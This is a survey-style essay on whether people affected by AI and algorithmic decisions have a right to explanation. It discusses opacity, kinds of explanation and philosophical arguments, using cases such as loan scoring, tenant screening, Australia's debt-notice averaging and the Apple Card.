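# Whether people affected by AI decisions are owed an explanation

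## The question and the terms it uses

A right to explanation is a moral or legal claim that obliges a decision-maker to explain a decision to the person it affects. The phrase spread as banks, courts, employers and public agencies began to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially machine learning, in which a program adjusts a model's settings until the model fits a large set of past cases. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether people have such a right, who would have to honour it, and what would count as an explanation. Lawyers also dispute whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, contains one.

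A single refused loan illustrates most of the disagreement. A bank uses a model fitted to the records of earlier borrowers to score the risk that a new applicant will not repay. An engineer built the model. A loan officer enters the applicant's details and reads the score. The bank then sends her a rejection letter without giving any reasons.

### Explainable to whom?

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) considers what each person involved with a system of this sort has to know. An employee who enters a date of birth must know that the system expects the year first, or the output will be meaningless. The employee who acts on the output must know that a value of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The engineer must know which internal variables carry the inputs through to the score, or she cannot efficiently change how the model behaves. The applicant needs to know how her own circumstances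 counted, for instance that her low income went against her, and she may not know this even when the employees and the engineer know everything their jobs require.

Zednik generalizes the point with a definition from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to explaining what it does. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person, so a bank's claim that its scoring system is explainable is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) is devoted to this question, and sorts the people around a system by role, from those who build it to those whose records were used to train it.

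The engineer does not fully understand the model. Zednik points out that developers can usually read every number in a model but are still often the first to ask for more explanation, because the numbers interact in ways that are nearly impossible to follow. But the engineer understands the model well enough to maintain and improve it, which is far more than the applicant understands.

This report uses four terms for the parties involved. The *developer* is the organisation or people who build an AI system. The *operator* is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, in this case the bank. The term in the EU's AI Act is "deployer", and Tomsett and colleagues use "operator" more narrowly, for whoever handles the inputs and outputs. The *affected person* is the individual whom a decision concerns or whose life it changes. The term in EU data law is "data subject". The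 *responsible human* is a person who has authority over the decision, can change it and must answer for it.

That last person can be hard to find. In Tomsett and colleagues' loan example, the customer-facing employee only passes the decision on, because more senior staff have already settled what the bank will do with a given score. An applicant who complains to that employee may therefore be talking to someone who can neither give the bank's reasons nor change the outcome. Their bail example is simpler, because the judge both consults the system and decides.

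### Secrecy and complexity

The applicant may be unable to learn how the bank's model scored them for two different reasons. The bank may refuse to disclose how it scores people, perhaps to protect a trade secret or because it fears that applicants would game the score. Or the model may be so complicated that nobody, including the developer, can follow how it gets from input to output. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) uses "algorithmic opacity" only for systems whose own designers cannot see how they reach their results. An *opaque system*, in the broad sense, is one that people cannot follow from input to output, because of either secrecy or complexity.

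These kinds of opacity need different remedies. A law could end opacity through secrecy by compelling the bank to publish its method. Publication does very little against complexity, because several million parameters are no easier to understand once they are public. The sociologist Jenna Burrell also identifies an intermediate case, in which experts can understand the system but ordinary people cannot. John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls this "illiterate opacity". An applicant in that position needs someone to explain the system more than she needs it disclosed.

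Complexity is also not an absolute barrier to understanding a system. When Humphreys writes of systems that a person *cannot* know, he means cannot in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. Zednik infers that better analytic tools can shrink the set of such systems. Taylor describes companies adding their own layers of opacity to whatever opacity the system already has. If a bank tells the applicant that "nobody can explain the model", she cannot tell from outside whether the mathematics is too complex to explain or the bank is keeping a secret.

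### The whole system and the single decision

A bank can accurately explain how its scoring system works without explaining a particular applicant's score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguish explanations of a system's functionality from explanations of a specific decision. An explanation of functionality covers the system's general logic, including the types of data it uses, its categories and criteria, its purpose and its expected consequences. To explain a specific decision, the bank would have to tell the applicant which facts about her went into the score and how much weight each one carried. The bank can explain only the functionality before it has scored anyone, but it can explain either afterwards.

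A simple scorecard illustrates the difference. Suppose a lender gives 200 points for a steady income and 150 for five years of loan history, refuses anyone below 300, and considers nothing else. An applicant with a steady income and no loan history gets 200 points, and the explanation of her refusal is that she lacked the loan history. If the lender publishes the scorecard, she can work this out before she applies. Wachter and colleagues allow for this exception, where the model is simple and fully disclosed.

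This shortcut doesn't work for a large neural network. The bank could publish an accurate leaflet listing the network's inputs, such as income, age and address, and its output, default risk, and the applicant could read all of it without learning why the bank turned her down.

### A missed airport pick-up

The word "explanation" has several meanings, and *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) uses an example that helps to distinguish them. Aruna fails to collect her friend Myisha from the airport because Aruna is ill. This is a *causal explanation*, an account of what caused an outcome or would have changed it. The illness kept Aruna at home, but she need not have decided to stay there. She might have been asleep with a fever when the plane landed.

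If Aruna were instead healthy and stayed away because her son had the fever, the explanation would cite her *motivating reason*, the consideration she actually acted on. Vredenburgh calls this an intentional explanation and takes no position on whether it is a special kind of causal explanation. Myisha, who had to pay for a taxi, might accept that this was Aruna's reason and still wonder whether it was a good one. To answer that, Aruna would need a *normative explanation*, which gives the reasons that are supposed to make a decision or rule right. She might say that a feverish child should not be alone and that Myisha could get home by herself.

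A person's motive for doing something can differ from the good reasons for doing it. Suppose Aruna had really stayed in to watch football, and her son happened to fall ill during the match. His illness was a good reason for her to be at home, but it was not why she stayed. Philosophers use *justification* for the reasons that show a decision to be right, whether or not those reasons produced it. Institutions can exploit this difference, since a bank that refused somebody for a bad reason can usually come up with a respectable one afterwards.

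In Taylor's mortgage example, a bank tells an applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. This causal explanation may be correct, and it is useful to her because she now knows what to work on. But she might reasonably ask why loan history counts. It may be a sign that someone handles credit responsibly, or it may only go along with being well off, in which case the bank is indirectly favouring affluent people. The causal explanation would be the same in both cases, so only an account of the bank's reasons would distinguish them. Taylor thinks asking the scoring system for its motivating reasons is as futile as asking a cloud why it rained on her, because any motives belong to people.

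### What "owed" means

Most people would agree that a considerate bank explains its refusals. Saying that the bank *owes* the applicant an explanation is a stronger statement. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. In the entry's example, an employer's duty to pay wages is a duty to the employee in particular, so she is the one with the complaint if the money does not arrive.

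Explanations, like wages, can be owed or merely given. If a bank only has a habit of writing helpful letters, it can stop to save money and nobody has grounds to object. But if it owes explanations, an applicant can demand one, and the bank wrongs her if it stays silent. Vredenburgh argues that people need a claim to explanations because, with anything weaker, they would get them only when decision-makers felt like giving them. In a 2020 Stanford HAI interview, *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh*, she adds that a right gives an individual standing to object even when the system that turned them down is better for people overall.

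Showing that explanations are useful is not enough to establish a right to them. Taylor, following Vredenburgh, argues that a right places a burden on whoever must provide the explanation, and that this burden has to be justified. Vredenburgh sets three conditions. The right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, it must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and its burden must be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it. The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests, follow the rules and correct mistakes within an institution.

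A person can believe that explanations do a lot of good and still deny that anyone has a right to them. She might think that regular audits would protect applicants just as well, or that the drawbacks of such a right are too great. Taylor thinks that taking the demand for explanations seriously would mean scrutinising institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised actuaries and bank managers. Vredenburgh herself says in the interview that some opaque algorithms may find complex patterns that make decisions fairer, and that a strict duty to explain could mean giving those up.

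### The positions and three cases

Some people think that decision-makers owe reasons to the affected person herself. Without reasons, she cannot spot a mistake, change her behavior or judge whether the institution has treated her fairly, no matter how much engineers and auditors know.

Others hold that a reliable system is enough, provided that independent people check it. Doctors already recommend some treatments with strong evidence behind them but no good explanation of how they work, and on this view the evidence of good outcomes is what protects the patient.

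Another view is that the affected person should get a justification and a means of *contestation*, a way to challenge the decision as mistaken or unfair and have somebody consider the challenge. On this view, an account of the model's inner workings is mostly irrelevant, because she disputes whether the bank was right to refuse her.

The disagreement is partly about values and partly about what is technically possible. When a model is too complex to follow, engineers often use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a second method produces after the model has given its output. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* describes such explanations as approximations that are not guaranteed to be accurate and that become less reliable as models grow more complex. More complex models also tend to be more accurate. If both claims hold, a right to true explanations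 may require somewhat less accurate models, and people who weigh explanation and accuracy differently will disagree even if they agree on the facts.

How plausible each position seems depends a good deal on the example. In the loan case, one applicant is dealing with one private firm. The refusal may hurt her badly, but she can sometimes try another lender, and if she learns which factors counted against her, she can often do something about them.

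Parole is a harsher case. A prisoner asks a board for release, and the board may consult a computer-generated estimate of his risk of reoffending. The state holds him by force, and he cannot apply elsewhere. Some of what counts against him may be in his past, which he cannot change by following advice about his future conduct.

Flight safety fits the pattern worst, so it is a useful check on arguments built around loans. Arkoudas, in *On AI Ethics and Regulation*, names MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, as a chief cause of the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 346 people. MCAS was conventional software with no learned model, so the case is only an analogy for AI. The software affected many passengers at once, although none had applied for anything and no official had assessed them individually. They needed the software to be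 safe, and an explanation in mid-air would not have helped them. Their families can still ask for reasons, and the reasons they want concern the whole system, including how the manufacturer designed and tested it and why regulators let the aircraft fly.

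## The case that the affected person is owed reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools, where only eight percent of eighth graders were doing maths at grade level. The city adopted IMPACT, a teacher-rating model that Mathematica Policy Research had developed, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had watched colleagues go, asked how the city could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

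Vredenburgh quotes Bax near the start of *The Right to Explanation*. People who believe that decision-makers owe reasons to the affected person would side with Bax whether or not somebody understood IMPACT, as a defender of the city might reply. Even if the firm had convinced a panel of statisticians that the ratings were sound, nothing the panel learned would have reached the teacher who lost her job.

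### What other people's understanding leaves out

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, describe the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom the Red Cross turned down for a job. Her background report from ChoicePoint included a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamines. She had no criminal history, and ChoicePoint's system had confused her with a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. The company held enough accurate information to tell the two women apart, including her address and Social Security number, but its instant-report product did not use it.

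ChoicePoint's staff could have understood every step of the matching process without knowing that this report was wrong. Spotting the error took someone who knew both what the report said and that this Catherine Taylor had never faced a drug charge, and the obvious candidate was Taylor herself. An audit doesn't solve this problem. If an auditor samples a thousand reports and finds 990 correct, buyers learn roughly how accurate the product is, but no applicant learns whether her own report is correct.

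A person who cannot see the reasons for a decision also cannot respond to them. In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or look after himself, and his mother Carmen wanted him to move into her apartment. The manager of her complex screened him with CrimSAFE, a product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The report indicated a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, charge or outcome. Mikhail had no convictions. The manager turned him down, knowing no more about the supposed record than Carmen did. As Rubel and colleagues point out, Catherine Taylor at least knew that she had to disprove a drug charge, whereas Carmen Arroyo did not know what accusation to answer.

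People also need reasons in order to plan, even if the system makes no mistakes. A teacher with a poor rating wants to know what to do differently next year, and it doesn't help her that an analyst at the firm could work it out. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, makes the same point about external auditors. They could help enforce a right of redress or support an accusation of bias, but their findings would not give affected people information to act on.

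Someone else could do the checking, answering and planning for her, as lawyers and union representatives often do. Rubel and colleagues allow that an advocate or other representative may receive the information instead. But an advocate has a duty to use it on her client's behalf, while the developer's engineers and the operator's auditors have other jobs, and their employers may lose money if they find in the affected person's favour. The argument is therefore an objection only to leaving the knowledge with people who do not act for her.

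### Rights as limits on discretion

None of this yet shows that the school district had a duty. To argue that it did, Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights. On this account, rights limit the discretion of people and institutions, and a limit is justified if it is a necessary and feasible way to prevent the unacceptable results of unlimited discretion. Freedom of association, for example, lets people choose whom they gather with and stops officials from breaking up groups whose politics they dislike.

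The account's method is to compare two worlds. In one, decision-makers explain their decisions only when they choose to, and the question is what complaints the people subject to those decisions could reasonably make. In the other, decision-makers must explain their decisions, and the question is whether anyone could reasonably reject that burden. Vredenburgh's three conditions for a right organise the comparison.

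Vredenburgh uses Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* to illustrate a world without the right to an explanation. The authorities arrest Josef K. and execute him about a year later, and he never learns the charge or the procedure. Vredenburgh thinks the story horrifies readers because the outcome feels both arbitrary and inevitable. It feels arbitrary because Josef K. could not have adjusted his conduct to rules he did not know, and inevitable because he could not contest the decision and show his innocence.

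He lacks informed self-advocacy, which Vredenburgh divides into three abilities. *Representation* is the ability to present one's interests and values to the people who make the rules. In public life this includes an equal opportunity to influence decisions. A firm's customers or employees generally have no claim to that, but they still have a stake in the firm considering their interests, which they usually know better than its managers do.

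Her example of representation comes from American rulemaking, in which an agency that proposes a rule must publish its reasons, its legal authority and the need for the rule. In late 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality. If it had only asked the public whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question or known which considerations were relevant, so their answers would not have conveyed what they wanted.

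*Agency*, in Vredenburgh's sense, is the forward-looking ability to learn the rules and organise one's conduct to meet them, perhaps over years, as people do when they train for a profession. *Accountability* is the backward-looking ability to get a mistake or an unfair decision put right. Agency depends on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend three years qualifying for a post if the application can be rejected over a clerical error that nobody will correct.

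These abilities call for different explanations. A person who wants to comment on a rule, or to dispute how an official applied it, needs a normative explanation that states the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, she needs a causal explanation, which for Vredenburgh states what generally brings about the result the rule-makers want, such as what makes people repay loans. It need not describe how the bank's model processed one file. Vredenburgh thinks such explanations also discourage gaming. Suppose a university ranking uses mental health services and recreational facilities as signs of student welfare. A university that knows only these signs may build the facilities without making its students any better off, whereas one that knows what helps students can improve their welfare.

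### Institutions that people cannot avoid

Vredenburgh limits her argument to institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary, and does not think every obscure rule wrongs somebody. In a hierarchy, some people set the rules, apply them with discretion and back them with sanctions, while knowledge of the rules and the facts is scattered across many offices. This gives the people at the bottom reason to fear abuse and makes it hard for those at the top to see whose interests they are affecting. But hierarchies also produce a great deal that people value, and Vredenburgh doubts that every difference in power justifies expensive safeguards.

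The further condition is that people cannot reasonably stay out of the institution. Courts and prisons meet it. Vredenburgh extends it to private institutions that distribute goods people need as a matter of justice, such as employers, because people lose so much by refusing to take part. If people cannot escape an institution, its power over them is legitimate only if they can follow its rules and get its mistakes corrected. Punishment, for example, is widely thought to require that the person could have avoided it by obeying, and people cannot deliberately obey a secret rule. Competition for scarce jobs is likewise unfair if only some applicants can find out how they will be judged.

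This argument also applies to paper bureaucracies, which can be as opaque as neural networks. Vredenburgh says that algorithms just make the stakes more vivid. The interest it appeals to depends on social arrangements, much as people have a strong interest in fair credit only in societies where they need property to carry out their plans. Some critics reject the argument's starting point, and Cordasco and Véliz directly attack its appeal to self-advocacy.

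### Kyle Behm's red score

Explanations take more work to produce than evidence of wrongdoing, so Vredenburgh has to show that evidence would not be enough. She considers Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, though no one had complained about his behaviour at work since. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that handles job discrimination, claiming that the companies' use of the tests was discriminatory.

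The Behms got that far on evidence alone. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Kyle's position whose fathers were not lawyers would have filed nothing. A colour means little to an applicant who does not know what the test measures or why an employer would care. Similarly, some employers use credit scores to judge whether applicants are trustworthy. A woman may learn that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score, but she is unlikely to see that the score is doubtful evidence of trustworthiness unless somebody tells her that the employer used it to judge that. Vredenburgh concludes that people need a normative explanation, because only that gives the reasons why a feature is supposed to be relevant.

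One could object that a free lawyer would help other applicants in Kyle Behm's position as much as an explanation would. Vredenburgh also demands free experts, which weakens her argument that evidence is insufficient. Her argument still has some force, because Behm's father, a lawyer, had only a colour to go on. A lawyer in that position can allege discrimination and ask a regulator to investigate, but he cannot say what is wrong with the employer's reasons until he knows what they are. Vredenburgh draws only a limited conclusion from the case. Discrimination law may be an unusual part of the labour market, and she does not claim that every employer owes every rejected applicant an explanation.

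### True, usable and affordable

A duty to explain must also be justifiable to those who would bear its costs, which poses a dilemma for Vredenburgh. An explanation helps the affected person only if it is both true and intelligible. One short enough for her to follow may leave out what mattered, in which case acting on it won't help her. A complete one may be usable only by an expert or someone who can afford to hire one. A bank could tailor each explanation to what the applicant can use, but it would then have to collect extensive data about her, document its decisions in minute detail and pay people to deliver the explanations. It seems that any explanation useful to the applicant would be too expensive to demand.

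Vredenburgh's solution is to narrow what the decision-maker owes. It must give the relevant rules, described at a high level, and the reasons for them or for applying them in this case. A bank may keep scoring people with a complicated model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that approximate the model. This keeps the predictive benefit but assumes that the approximation is good enough to rely on. She infers from existing law that the burden is bearable. British guidance on workplace discipline already calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action, and American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit.

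Even high-level rules can baffle people, and nobody has time to master the rules of every institution that affects them. Vredenburgh thinks it would be wrong to expect this of people, who have other things to do with their lives. She therefore argues that they also have a claim to help from experts and advocates, free of charge. Caseworkers have long played this role in welfare offices. Most of what these experts need to know is about the institution in general, so they can use the same knowledge to help many clients.

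An expert who sees many clients can also notice patterns that no single client could. American discrimination law already uses patterns, because motives are hard to establish in a single case. Under a rule of thumb that Vredenburgh cites, regulators treat a protected group's hiring rate as a warning sign if it is 80 percent or less of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The second rate is 60 percent of the first, so the employer has to justify its procedure. If free advocates had gathered complaints from many applicants like Behm, they could have looked for such a pattern.

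### The Australian debt notices

Knowing roughly how a rule works can be enough to show that a decision is wrong. The Australian government used an automated system to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits and generate debt notices. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights. Vredenburgh gives the divisor as 24, although a year has 26 fortnights.

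Suppose a casual worker earns 2,600 dollars in each of 10 fortnights and nothing in the other 16. Her income for the year is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The system therefore credits her with 1,000 dollars in each of the 16 fortnights when she earned nothing, or 16,000 dollars in total. It also understates her pay by 1,600 dollars in each fortnight when she worked.

Suppose a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight to a person with no income and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. She claims it only in the 16 fortnights when she has no work, and correctly receives 600 dollars each time. The system assumes she earned 1,000 dollars in each of those fortnights, 800 above the threshold, so it calculates that she was overpaid by 400 dollars each time. Over 16 fortnights this adds up to a debt of 6,400 dollars, although she owes nothing.

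To see the mistake, she only has to learn that the system spreads annual income evenly across the year and compare that assumption with her payslips. She does not need to know how the program handled her file or what any official was thinking. Vredenburgh reports that awareness campaigns publicised the method and that people used this information to correct mistaken notices.

The averaging rule is a single division, and the officials who ran the scheme almost certainly understood it. Their understanding did not protect the worker, because the facts that refuted the notice were in her payslips. The scheme is therefore a very good example of why an operator's understanding of its own system is not enough. It is a weaker example of a right to individual explanations, because people needed a general statement that anyone could publish. Such a statement could help because the error was in the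 rule, whereas in Catherine Taylor's case it was in the record. A description of ChoicePoint's matching method might have made her suspicious, but she had to see the report to know what to dispute. Rubel and colleagues accordingly argue that people have a claim to correct false information about themselves as well as to information about the system.

### Stakes, harms and benefits

Vredenburgh concedes that some decision processes may be too complex for any short set of rules to describe accurately. A simplified rule could give people an illusion of understanding and help an unfair decision-maker hide. But she does not want to ban all such processes, and proposes judging each case by what is at stake.

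The right does not apply when little is at stake. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to follow the rules. For high-stakes benefits, more abstract explanations are acceptable, because fair competition only requires that competitors be equally well placed to understand the criteria. The free expert could then be an AI system that answers questions, with human staff kept for appeals.

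Vredenburgh then asks how much depends on self-advocacy in a given society. In a very unequal society, poorer people may need loans to get an education, so correcting an error in a loan application matters more and explanations should be more personal. If the government made banks use several different scoring models, any one model would matter less.

The test is only as clear as the line between harms and benefits. Keeping a prisoner locked up looks like a harm, so a parole board should not rely on a score that he cannot connect to any rule he could follow. But somebody could equally describe parole as a benefit, an early end to a sentence that a court lawfully imposed, and then a vaguer explanation would do. Credit is also ambiguous. Vredenburgh treats it as an entitlement when she explains why American lenders must give reasons for every refusal, while employers must justify themselves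 only once there is evidence of discrimination. Yet a loan is easy to describe as a benefit. People have to decide what everyone is entitled to before they can apply the test.

Vredenburgh argues that the duty to explain is owed to the individual, who can demand an explanation even though much of its content is general. Its value to that person depends on other protections. Knowing why an office stopped a person's benefits, for example, will not restore them without a way to appeal. Vredenburgh also warns that the best response to a complaint is sometimes to create more routes to a scarce good instead of giving people better advice about the only route. Her argument does little for the passengers on the Boeing 737 MAX, who had no rule to follow or verdict to appeal.

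### Planning a life around a secret test

Vaassen asks what objection would remain to an opaque system that had no other faults. He imagines that every application for a government job goes through a program called GOV-1, which scores a questionnaire. Analysis has shown that no human committee or rival program chooses better candidates. Applicants can have a non-AI system reconsider their case, the government takes responsibility for mistakes, and the public trusts GOV-1. But it is unclear how GOV-1 weighs the answers.

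Vaassen defines opacity as a person's inability to grasp the causal explanations of a system's outcomes. If an opaque AI system selects candidates for government careers, a student who wants one cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or an international exchange, or whether she was wrong to give up her role in the student union for an extra maths course. She also cannot sensibly weigh that career against having a family or learning the sitar, because she does not know what the career would require of her. Audits and bias tests can fix many things, but they don't give her this knowledge. Vaassen adds that opacity also reduces responsibility, since people are less responsible for an outcome they had no reliable way to bring about or avoid.

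The affected person needs to know about patterns that hold across many circumstances. Learning that nearly everybody needs a degree would be very useful, but learning that a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of one narrow group by 0.02 percent would be pointless. Vaassen also notes that a list of the internal nodes the application activated would be a true explanation that nobody could use. The same demand applies to human committees, where unconscious bias may be the most robust pattern in their decisions.

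Individuals have this claim, including people who have not applied yet, because people make their plans before they apply. An explanation that arrives with the rejection letter is too late for the student who left the union. A government could therefore satisfy much of the claim by publishing guidance for everyone. Applicants might then imitate good candidates and make GOV-1 less accurate. Explaining what makes someone good at the job, as Vredenburgh prefers, instead of which signs the program picks up, would reduce that risk. Vaassen's argument is weakest for a prisoner whose score depends on his age at first arrest, which he cannot change.

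### Understanding what one cannot change

Rubel and colleagues address that prisoner's case by distinguishing *practical agency*, the ability to act on one's values, from *cognitive agency*, the ability to decide what to believe about one's situation and how to respond to it in thought and feeling. They take the idea of cognitive agency from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi and use Thomas Hill's work on benevolent lies to argue that it matters. Hill argues that a kind lie wrongs the person who hears it, even if she would have acted the same way had she known the truth, because it prevents her from understanding her own life. Rubel and colleagues think that withholding important information can wrong someone in the same way.

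Practical agency and cognitive agency support different claims to an explanation. A claim based on practical agency requires that the system has restricted what the person can do, that its effects weigh heavily on a significant part of her life, and that the information would help her correct or mitigate them. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors, and if it purports to judge things she is responsible for, such as criminal conduct. A claim based on cognitive agency requires only that the system affects a significant part of her life, and it usually calls for less technical detail. Carmen Arroyo could not undo what had happened, but she still had a claim to know that an automated check had decided the matter and had taken no account of her son's condition.

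This explains why the families of the 737 MAX passengers can demand reasons even though no explanation will bring anybody back. It also helps justify telling a prisoner which parts of his past counted against him. One objection is that so many algorithms affect people's lives that the claim covers nearly everything. Rubel and colleagues reply that music recommendations and suggested routes do not touch significant parts of a life, and that other considerations can outweigh any of these claims. They also think people would still have a claim to the information even if few used it, just as doctors must inform patients even though few refuse treatment.

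Their principles give the affected individual the claim, but leave open when other interests outweigh it and exactly who should receive the information. In Arroyo's case, the apartment manager could not have met the claim alone, because CoreLogic had not told the manager anything either.

### Trust after consent

Many decisions begin with the affected person accepting terms, and Kim and Routledge (2021) base their argument on that agreement in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. In their analysis, informed consent has four elements: the person who consents, the party she consents to, what that party will do to her, and the explanation under which she consents. A surgeon can usually describe a routine operation well enough for a patient to make an informed choice. A company that relies on machine learning often cannot describe what it will do with someone's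 data, because the technique is meant to find patterns that nobody specified, and the system may change as new data comes in. Consent given beforehand is therefore incomplete.

Kim and Routledge treat a company's request for consent as an invitation to trust it in matters that neither side can foresee. In their view, by making this request the company commits itself to answer for what happens, much as a person does by making a promise. People can reasonably accept the invitation only if they have some evidence of that commitment, and Kim and Routledge argue that the company provides it by being ready to explain afterwards.

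Kim and Routledge argue that people whom a company has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial explanation*. Their example is the Apple Card, which Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in 2019. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. On their view, if the system disadvantaged Jamie Hansson, she is entitled to know how it did so and which features of her data it used. Compensation alone would not be enough, because without an account of what happened nobody can tell what needs correcting or who must correct it, and because a genuine apology includes an explanation.

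A person may be unable to show that a company wronged her until it explains its decision, so a right reserved for people the company has wronged could be useless. Kim and Routledge also argue for a right to an *updating explanation*, which any user can request, harmed or not. They compare it to a hospital that removes tissue during surgery and later wants to use it for research. The patient could not have known about the research when she agreed to the surgery, so she should be able to veto the new use. Similarly, users need to know what a company has done with their data to decide whether to keep trusting it, because sensible trust changes with new evidence. The right extends to people whose data helped train a system they never use.

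The duty Kim and Routledge defend is owed mainly to individuals, though they suggest that a trusted third party such as a government agency could receive explanations on the public's behalf. Because the duty comes from consent, it fits the credit card case better than the parole board case. A prisoner does not choose to let the board assess him, and Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or where an institution may justifiably do without it. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest in those cases. Kim and Routledge also acknowledge that some companies profit from undisclosed data sales and manipulation. They expect explanations to help customers see that problem but not to solve it.

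### What citizens can demand

Some wrongs are hard to see by looking only at what each individual has lost. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with Black people were more likely than searches for names associated with White people to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record, whether or not the person had one. White people have relatively little personal stake in this, but Rubel and colleagues argue that they still have a claim to know about it as citizens, because a democracy's legitimacy depends on citizens having the information they need to judge how their society works.

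In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the public. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI concentrates this power. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. Lazar holds that using power for good ends is usually not enough. The powerful must also keep to proper limits and procedures, and they must have authority, which he thinks comes from the community's authorisation.

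Lazar argues that both requirements depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community can determine whether the powerful are meeting them. Citizens cannot hold officials to procedures if they cannot tell whether the officials follow them, and they cannot sensibly withdraw an authorisation if they do not know how officials are using it. He imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 1,000 residents as litter constables and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up rubbish you did not drop. You cannot establish that he is a constable, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him authority over you, even though it tried.

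In the Australian debt scheme, Vredenburgh is interested in the recipient who uses the averaging rule to correct her own notice, while Lazar is interested in the public learning that the government was applying a rule it should not have been applying. That matters even to taxpayers on steady salaries who never received a notice. Lazar's explanations cover the system's rules, the data behind it, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a small change in the input would reverse the result, and which people made the choices built into it.

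Lazar argues that when officials show their decisions were correct, they address only whether they used power well. This leaves open how they reached the decision and whether it was theirs to make. He also considers the patient who would prefer a treatment no one understands to one that is understood but works less well. He thinks medicine is a special case, because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A prisoner facing a parole board, or a borrower facing a bank, often has none of these assurances.

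The duty Lazar defends is wider than Vredenburgh's but gives less to each person. He says the powerful owe explanations to decision subjects as well as to the public, but he thinks a person often has no valid complaint if the decision about her was substantively justified, even when the public does. The powerful must be able to explain their decisions when the community asks, but they need not explain each one as they make it, and an explanation of the whole system may suffice. How much they owe also depends on whose power they are using. The requirements apply in full to a parole board, which acts in the public's name, but the procedural standards may not all apply to a bank, which ordinarily operates with the public's permission. The regulators who let the 737 MAX fly were acting for the public, so on this reasoning citizens can demand their reasons even if they would never have flown on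 one.

Lazar accepts that publishing how a search engine ranks businesses would help them game it, and that an army cannot explain its targeting to its enemies. In such cases he thinks the explanations should go to the public's representatives, in a secure setting if necessary. That could satisfy the community's claim, but if a bank gave its reasons only to a legislative committee behind closed doors, the applicant it had refused would still not know why.

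## The case that a reliable and audited system is enough

Patients who take aspirin usually cannot say how it works, and their doctors could not either until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it relieves pain. The drug had been on sale since 1899, and until Vane's discovery patients relied on evidence that it relieved pain and that a normal dose was safe. People who think a reliable and audited system is enough want the same kind of protection for someone who is refused a loan. In their view, she needs the bank to judge applicants correctly and someone independent to check that it does.

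The argument is strongest when requiring explanations makes decisions worse. Suppose a hospital can choose between two programs for screening 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a treatable cancer. An opaque program finds 95 of the cancers, and a program that fully explains its results finds 88. If the hospital picks the second program, seven more people go home with an undetected cancer and an explanation of the wrong result, and the hospital could hardly claim that it chose the program for their benefit.

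### Accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London defended this reasoning for medicine in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) summarizes his argument before criticizing it. Doctors have often used treatments without any theory of why they worked, so London sees no reason to demand more of a program. He argues that doctors should use the more accurate tool because they have a duty to prevent harm, and a less accurate one leaves some diseases undiagnosed and leads to needless tests for other patients.

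London limits this claim to fields where people know little about the causes. Parole may be such a field, because nobody has a good causal theory of why one released prisoner reoffends and another does not. But lenders know a fair amount about why people stop repaying, such as illness or the loss of a job. So it is less clear that the argument applies to loans, even if a complex model predicts defaults better than a simple one.

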